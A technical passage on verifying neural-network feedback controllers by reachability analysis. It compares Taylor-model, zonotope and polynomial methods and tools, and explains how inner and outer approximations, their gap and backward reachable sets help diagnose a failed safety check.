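The polynomial approximation of the network may be accurate even when the guaranteed bound on its error is loose. Huang and colleagues sampled the difference between their polynomials and three controllers on a square of side 0.2. The differences were around 10⁻¹² for the ReLU network and 10⁻⁴ for the sigmoid and tanh networks. The error bounds in the corresponding verification runs were 0.009 for ReLU, 0.020 for sigmoid and 0.019 for tanh. Samples can miss the largest error, but the bounds were at least 100 times larger than the sampled differences, which suggests that most of the error allowance was unnecessary. The bound has to allow for the network's output changing at its fastest possible rate between the points evaluated.

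The final comparison with the specification can also lose dependencies. In the spacecraft docking benchmark, the speed limit depends on the distance from the target. A tool that bounds the speed and the limit separately compares the highest speed with the limit at the shortest distance, even if no state has both that speed and that distance. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure to solve this benchmark to its nonlinear specification, but that may be only part of the explanation, because CORA's reachable set also grew too quickly.

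### Converting between Taylor models and zonotopes

JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. Taylor models, which combine a polynomial with an error interval, can describe curved sets that a zonotope can only enclose. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) presents a conversion between the two that preserves most of the dependencies.

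One of their examples is the set

y1 = 1.7 − 0.5e1 + 0.4e2 + 0.6e1² and y2 = 1.2 + 0.3e1 + 0.8e2 + 0.6e2²,

where e1 and e2 lie between −1 and 1. Each squared term lies between 0 and 0.6, so 0.3 plus a new noise term can replace it. The result is the zonotope

y1 = 2.0 − 0.5e1 + 0.4e2 + 0.3d1 and y2 = 1.5 + 0.3e1 + 0.8e2 + 0.3d2.

Each variable has its own noise term, d1 or d2, and the variables share only e1 and e2. Schilling and colleagues call such a set a structured zonotope and show that it converts back to a Taylor model exactly, with d1 and d2 becoming the error intervals. A common alternative is to enclose the set in a box before converting it back. Here the box has a 39% larger area than the zonotope and loses the link between y1 and y2.

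In each control period, their algorithm works as follows:

1. It converts a copy of the state's Taylor model to a structured zonotope and passes it through the network.
2. It simplifies the network's output to a structured zonotope and converts that to a Taylor model for the control.
3. It joins this to the original Taylor model of the state and propagates both through the plant.

The state's Taylor model never goes through the conversion, so it keeps the links between state variables from one control period to the next. But the control's Taylor model has separate variables, so the link between the control and the current state appears to be lost. CROWN-Reach keeps this link by combining CROWN's linear bounds symbolically with Taylor models. This may be one reason it needed far fewer pieces than JuliaReach to verify TORA's ReLU controller in 2026, although the tools also differ in other ways.

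With this algorithm, JuliaReach became the first tool to analyse all the benchmarks of the 2021 competition. The effect is clearest on the unicycle benchmark, where NNV, which connected separate programs for the network and the plant, lost precision quickly and ran out of memory. Without splitting the starting set, JuliaReach proved that three of the four state variables end in the goal region, but its lower bound for the fourth was slightly too low. It completed the proof in 93 seconds after splitting the set into 24 pieces. Sherlock needed no splitting because it approximates the network by a polynomial in the state, but it took 526 seconds.

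Sherlock's bounds diverged on the double pendulum and the airplane, which have several control inputs, while JuliaReach finished in 4 and 29 seconds. Schilling and colleagues modified the controllers to suit Sherlock for this comparison. Careful conversion cannot tighten loose bounds on the network itself, however. On TORA, JuliaReach's zonotope bounds on the network were coarse, and the splitting needed to compensate raised its run time to 2,040 seconds, compared with 30 for Sherlock.

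NNV's failure on the unicycle is also some evidence that tight network bounds are not enough. NNV's approximate stars gave far tighter output bounds than CORA's zonotopes on the aircraft networks that Khalife and colleagues tested, but NNV did worse than the zonotope-based JuliaReach on the unicycle's closed loop. The evidence is indirect because the networks differ, and NNV and JuliaReach also handle the plant differently.

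### One step at a time or several together

In the terminology of Akinwande and colleagues, a concrete analysis bounds each state variable after one step and starts the next step from the resulting box. A symbolic analysis describes several steps in one optimisation problem and bounds the state only after the last step. For eight steps of the rotating square, the concrete analysis gives a box 256 times too large, while the symbolic analysis gives the exact square because it computes a box only at the end.

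*Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) introduced the forward analysis that FaBRIC uses. Each extra step makes its mixed-integer program harder to solve, so Akinwande and colleagues split TORA's 15 forward steps into runs of 10 and 5, and the unicycle's 47 steps into four runs of 10 and one of 7. They box only between runs, once for TORA and four times for the unicycle, instead of after every step.

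A symbolic analysis can still be loose because it relies on a concrete one. *Closing the Loop* describes a method that first runs a concrete analysis over the whole horizon, then encloses the plant and the network over the resulting boxes at each step. It uses these enclosures to bound later states by linear functions of the starting state and the disturbances, which restores the links between variables and between times. But if the boxes are too large, the enclosures are looser than necessary. In the second step of the tanh loop, two parallel lines around the control must be 2.3 times as far apart over the loose interval [0.383, 0.868] as over the true one, [0.468, 0.783].

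### Tests that locate the looseness

Two valid outer sets for the same loop and time both contain the true reachable set, so any state in only one of them is unreachable. If changing one part of an analysis shrinks the outer set, the states it removes were excess, and that excess came from the part that changed.

The table applies this to one step of the tanh loop. The entries are the widths of the outer intervals, and the true width is 0.315.

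| Bounds on the network | Control treated as independent of x | Control linked to x |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two parallel lines | 0.491 | 0.322 |
| Exact | 0.485 | 0.315 |

Starting from the loosest analysis, linking the control to the state reduces the width by 35%, while making the network bounds exact reduces it by only 1%.

Similar tests are possible for the other causes:

| Change | What it measures |
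| --- | --- |
| Replace the network's bounds with its exact range | looseness from the activation functions |
| Start from a single state | mostly integration error |
| Use a finer step or a higher-order expansion | integration error, if the set shrinks |
| Encode two or more steps together | looseness from boxing between steps |
| Describe the control by linear or polynomial bounds in the state | dependency loss between state and control |

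The effect of shrinking the starting set is harder to interpret because the true reachable set usually shrinks too. It is therefore more useful to measure the excess width relative to the true width, which sampled runs can estimate. If x starts in [0.98, 1.02] instead of [0.8, 1.2], treating the control as independent still gives an interval 53% too wide. With the control linked to the state by two parallel lines, the excess falls from 2% to about 0.2%. A relative excess that stays about the same as the set shrinks therefore suggests dependency loss or boxing, while one that falls suggests the approximation of smooth curves. A ReLU neuron that switches on or off within the set is an exception, because its corner does not flatten in a smaller set.

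The gains from tighter bounds and from splitting the starting set are not additive. In experiments by Everett, Habibi and How, Reach-SDP's error was about a quarter of Reach-LP's on the whole starting set, but the two errors were almost the same after splitting. Comparing the methods only on the whole set would have greatly overstated the benefit of tighter bounds after splitting.

Several published comparisons change one part in this way. In their B1 comparison, Huang and colleagues replace an interval for the control with a polynomial in the state. Goubault and Putot test integration by using two step sizes. Their cruise control results are also close to such a test, because the two cars differ mainly in whether a network controls them.

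Comparing DRiPy's results with and without refinement tests how much the regions over which it encloses the plant and the network loosen the outer bound. For the medium controllers, refinement removed 74% of the outer set's volume on TORA, 72% on the unicycle and 99.5% on attitude control, so at least that much of each unrefined set was excess.

Comparisons between complete tools are less informative. CORA and JuliaReach differ in their network bounds, set representations and plant solvers, so CORA's proof for the quadrotor does not show which part of JuliaReach's analysis was too loose. JuliaReach's success with a smaller starting set does not identify the cause either.

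### How the controller affects the bounds

Some controllers are harder to bound than others, so choosing the controller with the tightest outer interval can mean choosing one that does less to bring the states together. For example, halving the tanh controller's output to u = −0.25·tanh(x) increases the true width after one step from 0.315 to 0.358. But the outer interval computed by treating the output as independent of x shrinks from 0.485 to 0.442.

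A large Lipschitz constant causes particular trouble for ReachNN. For a network with Lipschitz constant L, inputs in a box of maximum width w, and a polynomial of degree dᵢ in input i, one of its error bounds is

(L/2)·√(1/d1 + … + 1/dₙ)·w.

Huang and colleagues compared two controllers for a pendulum on a cart, a system with four state variables. The original controller had a computed Lipschitz bound of 874.5, and a retrained version had a bound of 14.7. For a box 0.05 wide and a polynomial of degree 1 in each input, the formula gives an error of 43.7 for the original and 0.74 for the retrained version.

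ReachNN can also compute a tighter bound by dividing the input box into small cells and evaluating the network at their centres. Keeping the error from the spacing below 0.01 would require 8,745 divisions per input for the original network and 147 for the retrained one. With four inputs, that is about 5.8 quadrillion cells for the original and 467 million for the retrained one.

To retrain the controller, Huang and colleagues used a form of distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate an existing one. They sampled inputs and outputs of the original and minimised

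average imitation error + λ·(product of the layers' norms).

A layer's norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a change in its inputs, so the product of the layers' norms is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network. λ determines how much weight training gives to a small Lipschitz constant relative to close imitation.

For the original controller, the error bounds grew so quickly that the analysis became unusable by the tenth of 25 steps. The retrained controller had much tighter outer sets. The two controllers behaved comparably in simulations, but Huang and colleagues do not quantify any loss in performance.

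The penalty may not explain the whole improvement, because the architecture also changed, from five layers with 100, 1, 2, 1 and 2 neurons to three layers of 50. Both Lipschitz constants are upper bounds, so the true ratio between the networks' steepest slopes may be smaller than the computed ratio of about 60. Methods that do not rely on a Lipschitz constant may benefit less from the retraining.

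A proof for the retrained network does not apply to the original, because the two may differ at inputs that were not sampled. An engineer can either deploy the retrained network or bound the difference between the two loops. Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese (2025), in *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers*, take the second approach for controllers that compute each command by solving an optimisation problem. They train a network to imitate the controller and compute an outer box for the loop with the network. They then enlarge the box by a bound on how far the trajectories of the two loops can drift apart. The enlarged box contains the reachable set of the original loop, but it is looser when the network imitates the controller poorly.

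Controllers can also be trained directly on sets of states. For the competition's robust navigation controller, each weight update accounted for a whole set of states around the given state. This controller was much easier to verify than the standard one. Both have two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons, so the training method is the main difference between them.

The two double-pendulum controllers do not allow such a comparison, because the "more robust" one has to keep the state within narrower limits.

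Sasaki and colleagues describe the tool immrax as differentiable throughout, so a training algorithm can calculate how each network weight affects the closed loop's outer set and adjust the weights to tighten it.

A controller that gives tighter bounds may perform worse, as the halved tanh controller illustrates. The robust navigation controller still avoids the obstacle and reaches the goal, as the other navigation controller does. But the benchmark measures only whether tools can verify this and how long they take, not the controllers' energy use or the smoothness of their paths.

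## What the gap says about a failed verification

When Goubault and Putot presented RINO in 2022, they listed three uses for its bounds. The outer approximation can verify a property, the inner one can refute it, and the two together let users assess how conservative the analysis is. The third use works only when the gap between the two approximations is small, which proves that the outer bound is tight. A large gap is compatible with either a bad controller or a loose analysis, so an engineer with an unresolved check cannot tell from it whether to retrain the network or compute tighter bounds.

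### What a small gap proves

The true reachable set lies between the inner and outer approximations, so the outer set exceeds it by at most the gap between them. For a single variable, this also holds at each end of the interval. In the loop x⁺ = x − 0.5·tanh(x), with x starting between 0.8 and 1.2, the upper end after one step is 0.763 for the inner interval and 0.789 for the outer one. The true maximum is between these values, so the outer bound is at most 0.026 too high.

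The inner and outer bounds are useful even when they leave a safety check unresolved. Suppose x ≥ 0.78 is unsafe after the step. The outer bound shows that the state exceeds this limit by at most 0.009, and the inner bound shows that if the loop is safe, its margin is at most 0.017. An engineer who requires a margin of 0.05 can therefore reject the controller without knowing whether it violates the limit, and one who can tolerate an overshoot of 0.01 can accept it.

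### Two limits with the same result

The table applies the same two intervals to four different limits. The true maximum is 0.783.

| Unsafe states | Result from the bounds | True behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x ≥ 0.75 | refuted | violation |
| x ≥ 0.78 | unresolved | violation |
| x ≥ 0.785 | unresolved | safe |
| x ≥ 0.80 | verified | safe |

The gap is 0.051 in every row, so it cannot distinguish the violation at 0.78 from the false alarm at 0.785.

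Of this 0.051, the outer interval's excess accounts for 0.024 and the inner interval's shortfall for 0.027, but the split differs between the two ends. At the upper end, the outer interval extends 0.006 too far and the inner one stops 0.020 short. At the lower end, the outer excess is 0.018 and the inner shortfall is 0.007. The system therefore violates most unresolved upper limits but meets most unresolved lower ones, where the failed verification is a false alarm. The bounds alone don't show this difference, because both intervals have the same centre, 0.619.

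A little more computation resolves both cases. For the limit of 0.78, a single run from x = 1.2 ends at 0.783, which proves the violation. For the limit of 0.785, cutting the starting interval in half is enough to prove that the limit holds. The upper half, from 1.0 to 1.2, has an outer bound of 0.7845, and the lower half stays far below the limit.

### Why a large gap is ambiguous

Goubault and Putot suggest refining the analysis when the gap grows, but the inner approximation may account for all of the lost precision. In B1 with the sigmoid controller, the outer range of x1 looked tight compared with samples, even though the inner interval was only a quarter as wide at the end of the run.

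If the inner interval is empty, the gap equals the full width of the outer interval, even when the outer interval is tight. The inner interval was empty for most of the variables in the 2022 benchmarks. A controller that draws trajectories together makes an empty inner interval more likely, so a controller that works well can still have a large gap relative to the outer width.

Checked runs can reduce this ambiguity. In the tanh loop, runs from 0.8 and 1.2 end at 0.468 and 0.783, and by continuity the loop reaches every value in between. Using this interval as the inner approximation reduces the gap from 0.051 to 0.024, and the remaining gap is entirely excess in the outer approximation. In larger systems, the runs may miss the extreme states, so part of the remaining gap may still come from an inner approximation that is too small.

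### Small gaps in several variables

Even a gap of zero in every variable does not prove that a joint outer set is tight. In the earlier example of x and y = 10 − x, the intervals [3, 5] and [5, 7] are exact, but combining them into a box causes a false alarm because the box overlaps an unsafe set that no reachable state enters. An empty joint inner set also proves little if the reachable set is thin, as in B1.

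### A refutation concerns the whole loop

A proved violation shows that the loop is unsafe from at least one starting state, but the network may not be the cause. The motor may be too weak, the starting set may include states from which no controller could keep the system safe, the sampling period may be too long, or the specification may be impossible to meet.

In the tanh loop, suppose the motor can apply any control between −0.5 and 0.5. From x = 1.2, the lowest state it can reach in one step is 0.7. If states with x ≥ 0.75 are unsafe after the step, the network causes the violation, because its command of −0.417 leads to 0.783 and −0.5 would have been safe. If states with x ≥ 0.65 are unsafe, every admissible command from 1.2 leads to a violation, so retraining cannot help. The engineer has to use a stronger motor, relax the safety limit or restrict the starting states to values below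 1.15.

### Testing whether any control would have worked

An engineer can separate these cases by testing whether any admissible control would have avoided the violation. Rober and colleagues compute the states from which some admissible control leads to a target in one step. The same calculation can serve as this test if the target is the set of safe states.

For a run of several steps, the calculation works backwards from the end. Let S be the set of safe states and T the last step. Define

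K(T) = S and K(t) = {x in S : some admissible control takes x into K(t + 1)}.

K(0) then contains the starting states from which some sequence of controls keeps the system safe until step T. Tools usually have to approximate K(0) as well. If the starting state of a violating run lies outside an outer approximation of K(0), no controller with these limits could have kept the system safe from there. If it lies inside an inner approximation, a safe sequence of controls exists, but the network did not apply one. If it lies between the two approximations, they do not determine whether a safe sequence exists.

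The test should begin at the start of the run, since by the time of the violation it may be too late for any control to help. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop. If it starts 40 metres from a wall, a controller can stop it in time. If the network doesn't brake until the car is 20 metres away, no command can prevent the crash. Starting the test at that point would lead to the wrong conclusion that the brakes were at fault.

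When the system has disturbances, the control must be chosen without knowing the next one. A state x is therefore in K(t) only if a single admissible control takes it into K(t + 1) for every admissible disturbance. Allowing a different control for each disturbance would make the test too lenient.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can compute such sets by calculating a value function over a grid covering the state space. Akinwande and colleagues note that it naturally supports backward analysis. But the grid becomes very large in high dimensions. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million points and six need a trillion. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies the method to existing controllers with uncertain state measurements, because approximation errors in set propagation can make an analysis too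 conservative to certify safety.

### When every state has a safe control but no network works

Even if every starting state has a safe control, a neural network may be unable to produce one for each of them. Suppose x⁺ = x + u, with x between −0.5 and 0.5 and u between −0.4 and 0.4, and the system is unsafe if x⁺ is from −0.2 to 0.2. Then u = 0.4 is safe for every positive x, and u = −0.4 is safe for every other x.

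From −0.5, the system can reach at most −0.1, so a safe controller must send it below −0.2. From 0.5, a safe controller must send it above 0.2. A network with ReLU, tanh or sigmoid neurons has a continuous output, so by the intermediate value theorem some starting state between −0.5 and 0.5 must end at exactly 0. Retraining cannot remove this violation. The engineer needs either a different starting set or a controller that can switch abruptly.

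### A forward version of the test

Goubault and Putot also use forward reachable sets to show that safe settings exist. In their example, a conventional controller with two uncertain gains drives a car. The car starts near position 0 and moves towards position 1, and positions of 0.95 or more are unsafe during the first four seconds. The inner approximation shows that some gains lead to a violation. They then bound the positions the car reaches whatever the gains are. This outer approximation stays below 0.95, so they conclude that some gains keep the car safe from every starting state.

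The conclusion does not follow from the definition alone, because different pairs of gains may avoid different unsafe positions. Suppose instead that the final position equals a single gain between 1 and 3, and all positions from 1 to 3 are unsafe. Every gain then leads to a violation, but the car reaches no single position under all gains, because for each position some gain avoids it.

In the original example, the missing step follows from continuity. The car does not reach 0.95 under every pair of gains, so at least one pair keeps it from ever reaching 0.95. Its position starts near 0 and changes continuously, so with these gains it stays below 0.95. For an unsafe set in several variables, a trajectory might avoid one unsafe point and still pass through others, so the backward calculation of K(0) is safer.

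### Finding the responsible commands

The test of admissible controls shows whether a better command existed but not which of the network's commands to change. Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023) search for these commands in *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, using Halpern and Pearl's formal definition of cause. Roughly, a set of commands caused the violation if changing them could have prevented it and no smaller set meets this condition.

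The method divides the controller's inputs and outputs into small cells and refines them until the simplified controller reproduces the violation. It then tries other output cells in simulation. If it finds a cause, the altered commands prevent the violation. If it finds none, it gives high statistical confidence that the controller did not cause the violation, whereas a starting state outside an outer approximation of K(0) proves this.

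Lu and colleagues tested the method on mountain car. The method assumes an exact, deterministic model and considers one starting state at a time, so a repaired controller still needs verification over the whole starting set. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) applies the same theory to black-box controllers and adds a degree of responsibility, which quantifies causes instead of only identifying them.

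### Disturbances, model error and rounding

An inner approximation may contain states that the system reaches only under particular disturbances. If this approximation overlaps the unsafe set, some starting state and some allowed disturbance lead to a violation. The robust inner set must overlap the unsafe set to show that a violation is possible whatever the disturbance.

This distinction also matters when the model is imperfect. Everett and colleagues include process and sensor noise with known limits, and an engineer can treat model error the same way. If the outer set still avoids the unsafe set, the proof covers the real plant as long as the model error stays within its limits. A refutation may not carry over, because the error that causes the violation may never occur in the real plant.

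Suppose an error between −0.02 and 0.02 is added to the next state in the tanh loop, and x ≥ 0.75 is unsafe. The ordinary inner interval is [0.455, 0.783], so some error in that range allows a violation. The robust inner interval is [0.495, 0.743], which does not reach 0.75. But every run from x = 1.2 ends between 0.763 and 0.803, so a violation occurs whatever the error is. The robust inner interval does not include these unsafe states because its slope bounds were loose.

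Rounding can matter when a limit is very close to the end of an interval. The lower end of the tanh loop's outer interval is 0.4497 before rounding. Rounding it to the nearest thousandth gives 0.450, which removes states that the analysis did not exclude, so a rigorous tool has to round this end down.

### A procedure for a failed check

These results suggest the following order of work when an outer approximation overlaps the unsafe set:

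1. Search for a violation by simulating runs, especially from starting states whose outer sets extend furthest into the unsafe set. Enclose any suspicious run with a validated simulation. If the enclosure lies inside the unsafe set at some time, go to step 5.
2. If an inner approximation is available, check whether it overlaps the unsafe set. For an unsafe set in several variables, use a joint inner set. An overlap proves a violation, so find a starting state that causes it and go to step 5.
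3. If the check is still unresolved and concerns a limit on one variable, compare the limit with the ends of the inner and outer intervals. This gives the largest possible violation and the largest possible safety margin, which may be enough for a decision.
4. Otherwise, find out which part of the analysis is loose, tighten it or split the starting set, and repeat the check. If the time limit runs out, report the property as unresolved.
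5. After a refutation, test whether any admissible control would have kept the system safe from the violating state. If none would, change the plant, the starting set or the specification. If one would, retrain or replace the controller, after checking that a continuous controller can meet the specification.
6. Before deploying the system, repeat the analysis with limits on disturbances and model error.

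Engineers use the gap between the bounds only in steps 3 and 4. It shows how close the decision is and whether the outer bound could still improve, but it is not enough on its own to determine whether the controller is at fault. An engineer who cannot compute inner sets can skip steps 2 and 3, as the tools in the 2026 competition did.

### Automatic refinement for linear systems

For linear systems without a neural network, a program can refine the bounds automatically. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that tightens both bounds until one of them proves or disproves the property.

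Their algorithm first estimates an allowed error ε from simulations. It then computes an outer set whose distance from the exact reachable set is at most ε, choosing the time step and other settings automatically. Because this bound is known, the algorithm can trim the outer set to get an inner one. For example, if both ends of the interval [2, 6] are at most 0.1 beyond the true range, [2.1, 5.9] is an inner approximation. If neither set decides the property, the algorithm reduces ε to between 10% and 90% of its previous value and repeats the calculation.

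Wetzlinger and colleagues tested the method on ten benchmarks with 48 to 1,000 state variables. It verified all eight safe benchmarks in one or two rounds and 1.7 to 144 seconds. It refuted one of the two unsafe benchmarks in four rounds and 10 seconds, and the other in three rounds and 191 seconds. CORA and JuliaReach were faster on both unsafe benchmarks, but they only checked that verification failed and did not prove a violation.

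They also prove that the outer calculation finishes in finite time for any positive ε. The error added in each time step shrinks with the square of the step length. Halving the step length doubles the number of steps but cuts the error in each to about a quarter, so the total error roughly halves. A small enough step brings the total error below any chosen limit.

This proof depends on the plant being linear, so it does not extend to loops with neural networks. In a linear system, the algorithm can compute the effects of the starting state and the inputs separately and add them. In a neural feedback system, the control depends on the state, and approximating the network adds errors that a smaller time step does not remove. The tanh loop advances in discrete steps and has no integration error, but its outer interval is still 0.024 too wide. In RINO's analysis of B1, smaller time steps even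 widened the outer intervals.

Splitting the starting set reduces these errors. At the upper end of the tanh loop's interval, the outer excess falls from 0.0055 for the whole starting interval to 0.0013 with pieces half as wide and 0.0003 with pieces a quarter as wide. But the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of uncertain variables, so refinement that works in principle can still take far too long.

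Even for linear systems, the refinement may never determine whether the system is safe. If the exact reachable set only touches the edge of the unsafe set, every slightly larger outer set overlaps the unsafe set, while every slightly smaller inner set misses it. The proof shows that each calculation for a given ε finishes in finite time, but not that the number of rounds is finite.

The trimmed inner set is also empty whenever some state variables have no initial uncertainty and no uncertain inputs affect them. Wetzlinger and colleagues encountered this with an autonomous car whose planned path was known exactly, and they recommend using simulation to search for violations in such cases. The competition's quadrotor has a similar limitation because only six of its 12 variables have uncertain starting values.
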